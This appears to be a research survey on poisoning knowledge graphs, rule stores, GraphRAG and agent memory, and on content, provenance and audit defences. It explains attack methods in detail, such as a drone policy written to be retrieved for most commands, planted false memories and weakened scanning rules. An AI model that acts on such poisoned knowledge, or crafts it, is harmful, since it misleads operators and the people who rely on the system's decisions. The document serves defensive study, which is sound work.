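The budget was very large. Ten percent is about 8,700 triples for WN18RR, or one for every five entities, and about 27,200 for FB15k-237, or nearly two per entity. ROAR needed at most 100 false facts in graphs of up to several million, although it attacked chosen questions and not the whole graph. An attacker who could enlarge a company's graph by a tenth unnoticed would have easier ways to do harm. The researchers also tried budgets from 5% to 25%. A small share of false triples clearly hurt RNNLogic on WN18RR, but adding more made little further difference.

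It is also unclear how much of the damage to NCRL depended on rules. An earlier attack that uses no rules, and instead picks false triples by comparing gradients, cut NCRL's score on WN18RR to 45.1, almost as low as the rule-based attack did. The attacker in the main test also had an advantage, because the rules to corrupt came from the same learner it was attacking. When the attacker took the rules from RNNLogic instead, NCRL's score fell only to 48.0, which is still lower than with random additions.

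To see whether the rules had changed, the researchers compared the 50 most confident rules for several relations before and after the attack. In FB15k-237, the attack disrupted the valid rules about people's professions, and predictions of professions became much worse. For two other relations, the researchers suspect NCRL had learned false rules with high confidence. This is reasonable evidence that false facts can distort a learned rule set. But the attack damages rules in general, and the study did not try to plant a specific rule, such as automatic approval for registered suppliers.

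### Adding one policy to a retrieval store

Writing a rule directly into the store requires more access but far fewer changes. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, attacked a research system that directs simulated drones, ground vehicles and a robot guarding five gates. Its store holds 60 plain-language operating policies, split evenly among workflows, rules of engagement and descriptions of what the machines can do. When an operator gives a command, the software retrieves the three most similar policies, and a language model, Llama 3.2, uses them to assign tasks to the machines.

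The attacker can add policies but can't change existing ones, read the operators' commands or alter the language model. The attacker also knows the embedding model and the three categories. Without access to the commands, the attacker writes a policy whose embedding is close to the average embedding of typical commands.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and one command is at (0.8, 0.6) and another at (0.6, 0.8). The software compares two embeddings by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. A genuine policy at (0.8, 0.6) scores 1.00 for the first command and 0.96 for the second. A false policy at about (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the commands, scores 0.99 for both. It beats the genuine policy on the second command and comes close on the first. The software retrieves three policies, so the false one doesn't need to rank first.

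The researchers wrote their false policy with words that recur across all kinds of command, which put it near the average. It told every machine to report to the same gate, which would leave the other gates unguarded. The software retrieved the false policy for 17 of the 20 test commands. For a command to secure all the gates, the policy ranked first, with a similarity of 0.844 against 0.832 for the next policy. For a command about an unknown vehicle, it ranked third, just high enough to reach the language model.

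Solanki and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any false policy reached the language model, and did not measure whether the model's decisions changed. Their summary describes even a minimal compromise as "sufficient to corrupt mission decisions", which goes further than the results. In the first example, the genuine policy, ranked second, required the machines to keep at least one machine at every gate. The model would have received both policies and might have followed the genuine one.

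Evidence from other systems is inconclusive. SubgraphRAG often retrieved false triples without adopting their answers, but a policy might have more influence than a fact, since this system exists to make the model follow policies. More false policies would probably make the attack more effective. With five in the store, they filled an average of 2.65 of the three places, so the model would seldom have seen a genuine policy that contradicted them.

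The figure of 17 out of 20 may not carry over to larger stores. The software retrieved three of 61 policies for each command, or about one in twenty. A store with thousands of specialised policies would more often contain three that fit a command better than one written for the average command. The paper also lists a single set of 20 commands for all its experiments, so the researchers may have fitted the policy's wording to the same commands they tested it on. But an attacker who knew which command to expect could write a policy for it and might do better. The unusual wording may also make such a policy easier to detect, and the paper's own detector, CLD-KB, relies on this.

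An attacker may not have to change the stored policies. Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) prove in *Logicbreaks* that additions to the input of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, can make it ignore Horn rules that it would otherwise apply correctly.

### When one triple is a rule

Some knowledge graphs store general statements in the same form as facts. The triple (person, subclass_of, agent) means that every person is an agent. A reasoning program combines it with a built-in rule:

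- (x, type, c) and (c, subclass_of, d) → (x, type, d)

In such a graph, anyone with permission to add a fact can also, in effect, add a rule. If the manufacturer's graph worked this way, S could add the single triple (registered_supplier, subclass_of, approved_supplier). The program would then approve every registered supplier, without a rule learner or 30 false approvals.

On the open web, anyone can publish a statement about a term that someone else has defined in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations. Such statements have changed the conclusions of real reasoning programs, though apparently by accident. *Validation Rules for Assessing and Improving SKOS Mapping Quality* (2013) cites the name "ontology hijacking" for redefining other people's terms in a way that affects reasoning.

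*Robust and Scalable Linked Data Reasoning Incorporating Provenance and Trust Annotations* (Bonatti, Hogan and colleagues, 2011) reports that a reasoning program run over data from many websites produced unexpectedly many conclusions. One cause was a document that made statements about the class "thing", to which every entity can belong. It would have led the program to put each member of that class into 55 additional obscure classes. Another document would have put everything with a stated type into nine irrelevant categories. Outsiders' statements also affected FOAF, a popular vocabulary for describing people.

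Bonatti and colleagues present these cases as careless publishing, and the harm was mostly many useless conclusions. They made the program ignore general statements from sources with no authority over the terms involved. But the mechanism would work equally well for someone who wanted the program to reach a particular false conclusion, because one document was enough to affect what it concluded about entities described on sites that the document's publisher didn't control.

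Banning all statements by outsiders would exclude many useful ones. SKOS is a standard for publishing and linking vocabularies such as medical classifications. Its designers deliberately allow people to add links within a vocabulary that someone else maintains, which they regard as enrichment. They suggest recording which statements come from the vocabulary's publisher and which from third parties. *Validation Rules for Assessing and Improving SKOS Mapping Quality* classifies a mapping as hijacking if it leads a program to infer a link that the original vocabulary neither states nor implies. This test detects outside influence, but the inferred link may still be correct.

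### Shared rules for scanning code

Software developers also share rules for finding security flaws. Each rule describes a dangerous pattern in code, and a scanning program reports every place the pattern occurs. In some products, a language model then judges the report or writes a fix.

Two of the products that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues assessed on paper accept such rules from outside contributors. In one, a malicious rule could raise an alarm about sound code, and the language model could introduce a real flaw while trying to fix the imaginary one. In the other, an attacker could contribute a bad rule or plant a stored note that a certain check gives false alarms, and the model might then dismiss real flaws.

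The researchers rated an attack as moderately feasible against the first product and moderately to highly feasible against the second. They judged that both had at least partial safeguards, such as some tracking of where entries came from. They tested neither product, so the risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

A false alarm would probably have to lead to a subtle flaw, since models mostly rejected recognisably unsafe code in the researchers' own experiments.

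Weakening a genuine rule could be harder to detect than adding a false one. A false alarm gives a developer some code to examine, but a weakened rule produces no report, so people may assume the code is safe. A contributor could also weaken a rule that many teams already rely on, through an attack known as a rug pull.

### Formal logic programs

Very little research tests what happens when an attacker changes the rules of a formal logic program. Corallo and colleagues call their study the first systematic evaluation of backdoors in neural-symbolic systems, but their attacker can't change the program. They mention work by Parmar that treats symbolic knowledge and reasoning as possible points of attack, but note that it includes no such experiments. They plan to study an attacker who can falsify the labels of intermediate concepts, but not one who edits rules. The closest experiment is probably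 Song and Hoehndorf's, in which a false axiom shifted what a network learned during training.

The gap may exist partly because some of the answer is obvious. A logic program applies whatever rules it contains, so nobody needs an experiment to show that a rule approving every registered supplier will approve them. But the effect of a change to the rules isn't always this obvious.

Adding a Horn rule can't remove a correct answer. Suppose an attacker wants the digit program to give 13 as a product, which its genuine rules make impossible. The attacker adds a rule that the product is 13 whenever the image shows a 7. If the image shows a 7 and the trusted number is 2, the program derives both 13 and 14 with the same probability. To make the program reliably choose 13, the attacker would also have to change the genuine multiplication rule. Supplier approval is easier to attack because a yes-or-no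 decision needs only one additional derivation.

An attacker may find it simpler to remove a condition from a rule than to add a new rule. In the earlier example, S started at 0.18 mainly because firm A's accreditation was doubtful. If an attacker deletes the accreditation condition from the approval rule, only the audit's probability of 0.9 counts, and S passes. This adds no facts or rules, and the edited rule keeps its name and its place in the program.

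Results from the clothing task show how much can depend on a rule's conditions. Corallo and colleagues analyzed one backdoor that made the network report a T-shirt. It succeeded in at least 99.7% of cases when the second item was compatible with a T-shirt and in none when it was incompatible, so the compatibility rule was the only thing blocking the attack. Deleting the rule's two conditions, on season and part of the body, would let the backdoor work with every second item and raise the highest possible success rate from about 0.6 to 1.

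Accuracy tests on clean images might not reveal that the compatibility rule, and the protection it provided, had been removed. An ordinary network without the rule was about as accurate on these images as the DeepProbLog system, at roughly 92% to 93% in most tests. An experiment could measure how often people or automated tests notice such an edit, and whether the network compensates for it if training continues.

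## Can poisoned facts and rules be recognised by their content?

Suppose firm F loses its accreditation and someone restores the triple (F, has_status, accredited). The false entry is identical to the one that used to be true, so examining it alone won't expose it. A content check has to compare the entry with something else, such as the facts around it or a list of outcomes that must never occur.

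### Deleting the least plausible facts

Xi and colleagues tried this against ROAR, their attack on systems that answer multi-step questions from embeddings. Their filter takes each fact's subject, applies the learned function for its relation, and measures how far the result lands from the object. It then deletes the facts with the largest distances, on the theory that false facts fit their surroundings badly. The table shows the cost, measured as Hits@5 on ordinary questions that the attacker was not targeting:

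| Questions about | No facts deleted | 10% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Medical diagnoses | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Freebase | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The filter weakened the attack. On vulnerability questions, raising the share of deleted facts from 10% to 30% lowered Hits@5 for the attacker's answer by 0.23, but it also lowered Hits@5 on ordinary vulnerability questions by 0.21. The attack lost a larger share of its score, since it had reached only 0.55 without a filter, but few operators would accept such a loss on ordinary questions. Attacks that also planted bait in the analyst's question were weakened less, because the filter does not change the question.

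The numbers are so poor partly because false facts are rare. ROAR added at most 100 of them to a security graph of 996,000 facts. Even if the filter catches all the false ones, deleting 30% of that graph removes nearly 3,000 true facts for each false one.

ROAR also picks its false facts by the distance that the filter measures. In the earlier example, the attacker chose a false fact about BusyBox that would have a distance of only one unit once training had moved BusyBox to the attacker's preferred position. A true fact about an unusual piece of malware might have a distance of three units, so the filter would delete it first.

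### Training on misleading questions

Xi and colleagues also tested a form of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on examples of the attack. They used ROAR to add bait to each training question and taught the model to give the original answer anyway. This reduced the success of backdoor attacks, especially when the training questions contained more bait than the attacker used. It helped much less against targeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer.

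Training the model to ignore bait in questions can't stop an attack that uses only false facts, because the analyst's question then contains no bait. The model learns its embeddings from a graph that contains the false facts. If the operator also draws the training questions from that graph, the model may learn some false answers as correct.

### Detectors for ordinary errors

Graph maintainers had reason to look for false facts long before anyone studied poisoning. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of the facts in NELL, an automatically extracted graph, are wrong. A deliberate falsehood added to NELL would be one more wrong triple among roughly 600,000.

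The survey divides error detectors into two families. Some learn rules about how entities normally relate and flag the triples that break them. Others use embeddings to estimate how credible each triple is. CAGED, one of the embedding methods, treats every triple as a node in a larger graph and trains with contrastive learning, which compares different views of the same item. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) explains that CAGED also reduces the influence of doubtful triples during training, so that they don't distort how it represents the sound ones.

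The false triple that lists F as accredited would probably pass both kinds of detector. F is an auditing firm, it has audited many suppliers, and most firms like it are accredited. The surrounding facts all support the triple because it used to be true.

Tests with artificial errors may not reveal this weakness. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), a study of retrieval from flawed graphs, creates such errors by replacing a relation with a vague one such as "related to", swapping it for an incompatible one, such as "parent" for "child", or replacing an entity with another, of the same type where possible. Replacing an entity can produce a believable falsehood, such as the wrong auditor for S. But the software picks the replacement at random, whereas an attacker would pick the one that best suited the attack's purpose and the surrounding facts.

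Some owners may even benefit when false facts are hard to recognise. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes that a company protect its knowledge graph as intellectual property by adding false facts to it, which presumably works only if a thief can't pick them out.

### Detecting vandalism on Wikidata

Vandalism detectors have the advantage of real examples. Trokhymovych and colleagues' system for Wikidata converts every change in an edit, including changes to triples, into text. A language model scores each change, and a second model combines the average score with details such as the age of the editor's account. Given a random reverted edit and a random sound one, the system scores the reverted edit higher 92.4% of the time.

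With this system, Wikidata's volunteers would have to review 29% of all edits to find 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% with ORES, the system then in use. People had reversed 6.2% of the edits in the test data, so volunteers reviewing 29% would also check about a quarter of the sound edits. Vandalism is rarer in the full stream of edits. If its rate were 0.24%, as in the 2016 count of rolled-back edits, only about one flagged edit in a hundred would be vandalism. If volunteers accepted missing 10% of the vandalism in the test data, they would need to review only 9% of the edits.

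These results are good for vandalism, but they are little evidence that the system would catch planned poisoning. It learned from edits that people had noticed and reversed, so any plausible falsehood that nobody noticed was labelled as sound in the training data. The system did equally well on a separate sample labelled by an experienced editor, but that editor could also have missed plausible falsehoods.

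The system's score also depends partly on who made the edit. A version that used only content did about as well as one that used only details of the edit and the account, and a version that used both did better than either. An attacker could therefore make a poisoned edit more likely to pass by using an old account with a clean record. Trokhymovych and colleagues published their code and data, and acknowledge that this could help someone design edits that pass.

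### Screening text in GraphRAG

Attacks on GraphRAG use false text, so a defender can examine the text as well as the graph. Liang and colleagues tested whether perplexity, which is high for surprising text, could identify the documents that their GragPoison attack added. For false text written by GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.53, little better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. For text written by a Llama model, the AUC was 0.68, and catching 80% of that text meant wrongly flagging 60% of the genuine text.

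*Hop-Decayed Influence* tests attacks on the summaries, links and scores that GraphRAG systems derive from documents, and reports even worse results for defenders. A perplexity filter missed at least 99.5% of the changes, and a defence based on paraphrasing missed at least 99.1%. These defences had almost no chance of working, because the reported results are for attacks that added links or altered numerical scores, and neither change produces the odd wording that such filters are designed to detect.

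Other defences change the question or the instructions given to the language model. The table shows how far they lowered the success rates of GragPoison and KEPo, the attack in which Chen and colleagues present a false fact as the latest development:

| Defence | Attack | Fall in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | GragPoison | 0 to 2.9 |
| Rewording the question | KEPo | 0.1 to 0.3 |
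| Letting the model use its own knowledge | GragPoison | 0.9 to 5.8 |
| Telling the model to ignore commands in retrieved text | KEPo | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Removing retrieved text that looks like a command | KEPo | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Rewording the question fails because the new version still concerns the same entities, so the system retrieves the same false relation. The two defences against commands fail because a false fact is not a command. The model's own knowledge helped most on medical questions, presumably because it had learned some of the right answers in training, but it would have learned nothing about an obscure auditing firm.

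Liang and colleagues also had GraphRAG answer each question three times and used a language model to compare the reasoning. Conflicting evidence might make the reasoning vary, so disagreement could be a sign of poisoning. This check stopped roughly 10% of the attacks on geography and medicine questions and none of those on cybersecurity questions. It misses an attack when GraphRAG uses the false relation instead of the conflicting evidence every time, because the three answers then agree.

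Another approach resolves conflicts between facts before they enter the graph. He describes a protocol that does this by comparing timestamps and confidence. It might do harm against GragPoison and KEPo, since both attacks give the false fact a later date than the true one.

### Checking values and answers

Experiments by He on a LightRAG system for UK building regulations included two content checks. The first removed any relation in the retrieved graph material that contradicted a table of 145 values taken from the official text, such as the minimum width of a staircase. The second used a small language model to compare every sentence of an answer with the sources it cited. If the sources did not support a sentence, the system withheld the answer and told the user to consult the original regulations.

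The table gives results for an attack modelled on GragPoison. It treats a refusal as an incorrect answer.

| Check | Attack success | Refusals on attacked questions | Correct on attacked questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Table of values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answers against sources | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |

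Checking against the table of values made no measurable difference. Adding the check changed accuracy on the attacked questions by less than accuracy varied between repeated runs of the undefended system. The check covered only about half of the questions and edited only relations, so the false text still reached the model through ordinary passages. The attack also tended to make false claims about where a regulation applied, and a table of values can't contradict those claims.

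Checking answers against their sources appears effective only because it withholds so many answers. Among the answers that got through, the attack succeeded about 17% of the time, slightly more often than with no check. In the main set of tests, the checking model never found a contradiction. It withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them, and these included most of the correct ones. Even a better model would have a basic problem, because a false passage fully supports the false answer that cites it.

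He also tested attackers who knew about the defences. One version of the attack moved the false claim to a quantity that the table of values didn't cover, but this was possible for only 32 of 72 questions. Another placed the false conclusion next to a sentence supporting it. With only the source check active, this version got 17 of 213 answers through, compared with 5 for the ordinary attack. A version designed to evade a different defence got 18 through, so the supporting sentence probably wasn't the reason for the increase. Neither check had stopped the ordinary attack by recognising it, so these attackers had little to evade.

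### Looking for policies that are out of place

Software can also screen rules written in plain language by their embeddings. In July 2026, Solanki and colleagues presented CLD-KB, which does this to defend the store of 60 drone and vehicle policies they had attacked. It retrieves the ten policies most similar to a command, tests them in order, and gives the language model the first three that pass. It permanently deletes any policy that fails.

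CLD-KB uses two detectors, and a policy fails if either one flags it. One detector, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around the embeddings of the genuine policies and flags anything outside it. It needs no examples of false policies.

The other detector uses the store's three categories (workflows, rules of engagement and machine descriptions). For each category, it finds the distance from the policy under test to the nearest member. It then calculates

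spread = largest of the three distances − smallest of the three distances

Suppose a workflow policy is 0.05 from the nearest workflow, 0.28 from the nearest rule of engagement and 0.33 from the nearest description. Its spread is 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.28, which is large because the policy clearly belongs to one category. The attacker's policies mixed vocabulary from all three categories so that the software would retrieve them for any command. Such a policy might have distances of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.27, a spread of only 0.07.

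In Solanki and colleagues' test, every genuine policy had a spread above 0.20 and every false one had a spread below 0.15. With the threshold set at 0.17, CLD-KB caught all 24 false policies without flagging any of the 60 genuine ones, and it added only about seven milliseconds per command. Two of the other methods caught 13 of the 24, and two caught none.

This perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the gap between the two groups and then tested it on the same policies. The formula, as printed, also favours the genuine policies. It compares a policy with every stored member of its category, including itself, so a stored policy is at a distance of zero from its own category, which raises its spread. A new, sound policy wouldn't have this advantage, and the test included no such policies.

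The false alarm count is also puzzling. The support vector machine alone caught all 24 false policies and wrongly flagged one genuine policy. Adding a second detector can't remove that false alarm if a flag from either one is enough. The two versions must have had different settings, or one of the figures is wrong. The spread measure didn't catch any false policies in this test that the support vector machine missed.

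Solanki and colleagues did not test CLD-KB against an attacker trying to evade it. An obvious method would be to write a false policy in the vocabulary of a single category, which would give it a normal spread. They expect the support vector machine to catch such a policy, but leave the experiment to future work. The support vector machine could well miss it, because both detectors measure how a policy is worded, not what it permits. "Approve suppliers that an accredited firm has audited" and "approve suppliers that a registered firm has audited" differ by one word, and their embeddings would probably be close.

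### Why false rules seldom contradict true ones

An auditor can check a formal rule by examining its consequences. Solanki and colleagues compared CLD-KB only with other outlier detectors, so their results do not include a detection rate for the audits described below. The case for these audits therefore rests on how they work, without measurements of how well they catch an attacker who is trying to pass them.

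The most obvious audit, testing whether a new rule contradicts the existing ones, always passes for Horn rules. Suppose every possible triple were true, so that every company was registered, accredited and approved. Every rule's conclusion would then hold, and no rule would be broken. Because this is possible for any collection of facts and Horn rules, no such collection can contradict itself.

In the supplier example, the injected rule that approves every registered supplier gives S another way to be approved, and nothing in the genuine rule makes it the only way. Even if another rule gave every registered supplier the status "rejected", the program would accept that S was both approved and rejected, because nothing in it specifies that a supplier can't be both.

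To make a contradiction possible, the manufacturer has to add a prohibition, which is a rule whose conclusion is "false":

- (x, has_status, approved) and (x, has_status, rejected) → false

Now the injected rule causes a contradiction, but only for suppliers that the store lists as rejected. S lacks an accredited auditor but isn't listed as rejected, so it still passes. A prohibition can be more useful where only one answer is possible. In the digit program, an attacker added a rule that made 7 times 2 equal 13 as well as 14. A prohibition on two different products for the same pair of digits would expose that rule at once.

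### Constraints on the graph

The manufacturer needs a stronger condition, that every approved supplier has been audited by an accredited firm. It can state this in the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a web standard for describing what a valid graph must contain. A SHACL "shape" would require every approved company to have at least one audited_by link to a firm with the status "accredited". A program called a validator then lists the companies that don't meet this requirement.

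This works because the validator treats a missing link as a failure, whereas a reasoner that follows the open-world assumption would find no contradiction.

Suppose that 20 of the manufacturer's 100 registered suppliers have sound approvals when someone injects the rule. If the database writes the rule's conclusions into the graph, the validator will report the other 80. If the database applies rules only when someone queries it, the validator may miss them, because the false approvals aren't stored as triples.

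The shape wouldn't catch the false triple (F, has_status, accredited), because that triple supplies the link the shape requires. It also wouldn't catch an injected rule that made every registered firm accredited, unless the shape ignored accreditations derived by rules. SHACL shapes can themselves be stored as triples, so an attacker with broad access might delete the shape.

### Searching for forbidden outcomes

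A logic solver can search for problems that could arise with future data, whereas a validator examines only the data that exists now. The manufacturer would ask the solver whether any set of facts could lead the rules to approve a supplier that no accredited firm had audited. With the injected rule in place, the solver would return an example containing just one invented company and the triple that registers it. The manufacturer could then reject the rule before it affected a real supplier.

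The same search would reveal that someone had deleted the accreditation condition from the genuine rule, by producing the example of a supplier audited by an unaccredited firm. In the clothing task, it would show that a program without its compatibility conditions could accept a T-shirt with ankle boots.

The result depends on how the manufacturer defines the forbidden outcome. As with the earlier proof, a ban on orders from unapproved suppliers would let the injected rule pass. The definition must be based on facts that no rule can produce, such as an accreditation that a named person entered. Searches over large programs can also take too long, so engineers often limit them to a few invented entities. An empty result then proves only that no example exists within that limit.

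Weighted rules complicate the question. An injected rule with a weight of 0.1 makes a forbidden approval possible but leaves S far below the manufacturer's threshold. A useful search would have to include that threshold and consider several new rules together, since an attacker could add many weak ones.

### Comparing conclusions before and after

In another audit, the software derives everything it can without the new rule, then with it, and lists the differences. This requires no list of forbidden outcomes. For the injected rule, the software would list 80 new approvals, and an employee who expected a minor correction would have good reason to block the rule.

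Such a comparison should include any triple that works as a rule. The entry (registered_supplier, subclass_of, approved_supplier) looks like a single new fact, but it would produce the same 80 approvals. A comparison would also have flagged the web document that Bonatti and colleagues found about the class "thing".

Maintainers of scanning rules can keep a collection of code with known flaws and run the old and new versions of a rule on it. If the new version misses flaws that the old one reported, they can investigate the change. But an attacker who can see the collection could weaken the rule only for flaws that the collection doesn't contain.

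An attacker can also write a rule that has no effect on current data, such as one that approves every registered supplier in a town where the manufacturer has none. The comparison would show no differences, and the attacker could register a company there a month later. A solver could find this rule because its search isn't limited to current data. The manufacturer could also repeat the comparison whenever the facts change, though the list would then include many legitimate differences.

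If rules help to train a network, the comparison has to include the intermediate concepts that the network outputs as well as its final answers. In Song and Hoehndorf's tests, the final answers barely changed when a correct axiom was missing. Comparing the concepts requires test images with known labels for them.

### Human review

Somebody still has to decide whether the 80 new approvals are a mistake or intended. Horn rules suit human review because they are short and readable, and few people would miss the problem with a rule that approves every registered supplier. A condition removed from an existing rule is easier to overlook, especially if the reviewer sees only the new version.

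The number of rules also affects how carefully each one can be reviewed. A company that adds a few rules a month can give each one far more attention than Wikidata's volunteers can give each edit, but one that imports thousands of shared scanning rules probably can't. If a company reviewed each rule only when it first arrived, it would still be vulnerable to a later malicious update.

The manufacturer could measure how well its review process catches false rules by having a trusted employee submit some to a test copy of the system. These should include a rule that applies to nobody yet and a genuine rule with one condition removed, since an attacker who knew about the audits would probably try both.

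## Can source tracking, access limits and cross-checks keep false knowledge out?

Content checks can't tell the restored triple (F, has_status, accredited) from the original. The original came from the accreditation body's register, but somebody typed the restored one into the database after the accreditation had lapsed. A system that records each entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and who added or changed it, can treat the two differently.

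*SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents with long-term memory, gives a theoretical argument for keeping such records. Its theorem states that some harmful entry will pass any filter that judges stored entries only by their content at retrieval, if an attacker can always find fluent text whose embedding is close enough to a question's. This is too strong as written, since a filter that rejects everything lets nothing harmful through. It is more convincing for filters that score each entry and accept those above a threshold.

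### What a source record can prove

A useful record for a triple lists the person or program that wrote it, when it was written, and the document and passage it came from. A record for a rule should list the rule's author, reviewer and earlier versions. If a program learned the rule, the record should also include the version of the graph it learned from.

Records can be forged too, so they need protection. One tool is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a document. Changing a single letter produces a different hash, so anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can detect the change. A digital signature also ties the document to a particular key. The accreditation body signs its notice with a private key that only it holds, and the manufacturer uses the matching public key to check who signed the notice and that nobody has altered it since.

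A valid signature proves where a statement came from, but not that it is true. Supplier S can sign a false report about itself, and the signature will be valid. The signature on F's old certificate also stays valid after the accreditation body withdraws the accreditation, so the manufacturer has to check an expiry date or a list of withdrawn certificates too. If the import pipeline signs every triple it writes, it will give a valid signature to a false triple extracted from a false web page.

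Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose signing each entry in the kind of company graph they attacked. The entry would carry a signed hash linking its current state to the import, code change or administrative action that produced it. If an attacker changed a property directly, the signature would no longer match. The database tool would pass the hash to the agent and flag any entry without a valid signature. The researchers have not built or tested this scheme.

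They also suggest that the tool return each entry's creator and modification date. They argue that this would have flagged the false nodes in all five scenarios that added nodes, because those nodes came from interactive sessions rather than the import pipeline. That is plausible, but the agent would have to act on the information.

### A formula for every conclusion

A source record on each triple doesn't show which approvals depend on that triple. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, solved this problem for databases by attaching a formula to each conclusion. Every stored fact gets a tag, such as a letter. The formula multiplies the tags of the facts used in each derivation, then adds the products if there are several derivations.

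Suppose F has audited suppliers S and T, and firm B has audited T and U. Let f be the tag of F's accreditation, which came from a web notice, and b the tag of B's, which came from the official register. The four audits have tags a₁ to a₄. Green and colleagues tag only facts, but a rule can be tagged too if its body includes a condition that the rule is in force. Let p be the tag of that condition for the approval rule.

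| Supplier | Formula for its approval | After setting f to 0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | p·a₁·f | 0 | withdraw |
| T | p·a₂·f + p·a₃·b | p·a₃·b | keep |
| U | p·a₄·b | p·a₄·b | keep |

When the manufacturer learns that the web notice was false, it sets f to 0 in every formula. Any approval whose formula becomes 0 has lost all its derivations. If the same website supplied other facts, the manufacturer also sets their tags to 0. The method also works when the database stores the approvals as ordinary triples, provided it stores their formulas with them.

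A plain list of sources would not be enough. F's accreditation would appear on the lists for both S and T, so the manufacturer would either withdraw T's sound approval or have to investigate it separately. Green and colleagues give an example in which two answers have exactly the same list, the facts r and s, but different formulas:

- first answer: 2r² + rs
- second answer: 2s² + rs

The term 2r² means that two derivations each use r twice. If r turns out to be false, the first answer disappears, while the second still has two derivations from s alone.

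The same method works for an injected rule. Suppose the rule that approves every registered supplier has the tag i, and S's registration has the tag g. The rule adds the term i·g to S's formula. Setting i to 0 removes the rule's term from every supplier's formula at once but keeps approvals that have a sound derivation.

The tags can also stand for other values. Green and colleagues prove that the database can calculate the formula once and then evaluate it in any commutative semiring. This is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic, including that the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but don't require subtraction. For example, replacing each fact's tag with the number of copies of that fact gives the number of copies of the conclusion.

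*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) mentions trust levels as another kind of tag. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 3, multiplication takes the lower of two levels, and addition takes the higher. If the web notice has level 1 and everything else has level 3, S's approval gets level 1 and T's gets level 3. A manufacturer that required at least level 2 for automatic approval would have blocked S's automatic approval before anyone discovered that the notice was false.

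This was close to the original purpose. In slides for a 2007 talk, Green and colleagues say they wanted to apply trust conditions and pass on deletions in ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between databases. For ordinary databases, *ProvSQL* (2025) describes working software that tracks these formulas, calculates probabilities from them, and extends the method to totals and other aggregates.

With recursive rules, a conclusion can have infinitely many derivations. Green and colleagues handle these with infinite series and give a way to tell when a formula is finite. The method also needs explicit derivations, which is a greater problem for neural-symbolic systems. An embedding has no such formula, because training lets each fact influence many numbers at once. A language model's answer doesn't have one either, because the passages in its prompt may or may not have affected what it wrote.

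### Provenance filters under attack

He tested a provenance filter on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The filter uses a manifest of approved documents and their hashes, and ranks text chunks partly by trust. A chunk gets a trust score of 2 if it comes from a listed document with the right hash, and −1 if it comes from an unlisted document. The table shows how the filter performed against the attack modelled on GragPoison, alone and with the two content checks described earlier. Refusals count as incorrect answers.

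| Defence | Attack success | Refusals on attacked questions | Correct on attacked questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Filter and table of values | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Filter and check of answers against sources | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The filter alone did best overall. Checking answers against their sources removed the last few successful attacks, but only by withholding most answers, including correct ones.

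No false text chunk got past the filter, even when He rewrote the false documents to rank higher. The attacks that still succeeded worked through the graph, whose merged descriptions of entities and relationships have no record of which document they came from. When He examined the full prompts for two of the questions where a later run of the attack had succeeded, the false claim was in those descriptions every time. The list therefore has to control which documents the software indexes, because by retrieval their claims have already been merged into the graph.

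A list of approved documents also excludes genuine ones until somebody adds them. He tested this with a real amendment to the regulations and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when the amendment was on the list, and 17 when it was indexed but not listed. The filter seemed harmless only because the amendment's wording reached the model through the same unprotected descriptions as the false text. If that route were closed, approving new documents quickly would be much more important.

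None of the false documents in these tests were on the list. The results show that an accurate list can work, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to get a document approved.

A less strict approach is to rank trusted sources higher without excluding the others. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on Aegis, an agent memory system from the author's own company. The test used 120 questions about past conversations and added three false memories for each, making up 1.2% of the store. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A content screen blocked none of the 360 false memories, which were ordinary sentences containing no instructions.

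Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of similarity to the question, trust and some other terms. Memories from the user's conversations have a trust value of 0.7, while those from untrusted channels have 0. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory ranks higher only when its advantage in similarity exceeds

0.7 × (weight of trust) / (weight of similarity)

With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, that threshold is 0.175. The false memories echoed the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of about 0.32, so they easily passed it. Accuracy was 31.7%, within chance variation of the result with no defence. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

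When the true evidence came from an untrusted channel, the higher trust weight cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% in a test with no false memories, because the system no longer retrieved the right evidence for any of the 120 questions. For the manufacturer, this would be like missing a genuine notice about F because it came from an unfamiliar website. However, the agent usually answered that it didn't know.

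Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would be satisfactory, which is plausible but more than a test of two settings can show. A threshold of 0.35 would have defeated these particular false memories, though it would still have pushed down true but untrusted evidence whenever a trusted memory was nearly as similar. Karunanidhi recommends, but does not test, a limit on the share of retrieved material that may come from untrusted sources. False memories could still fill that share.

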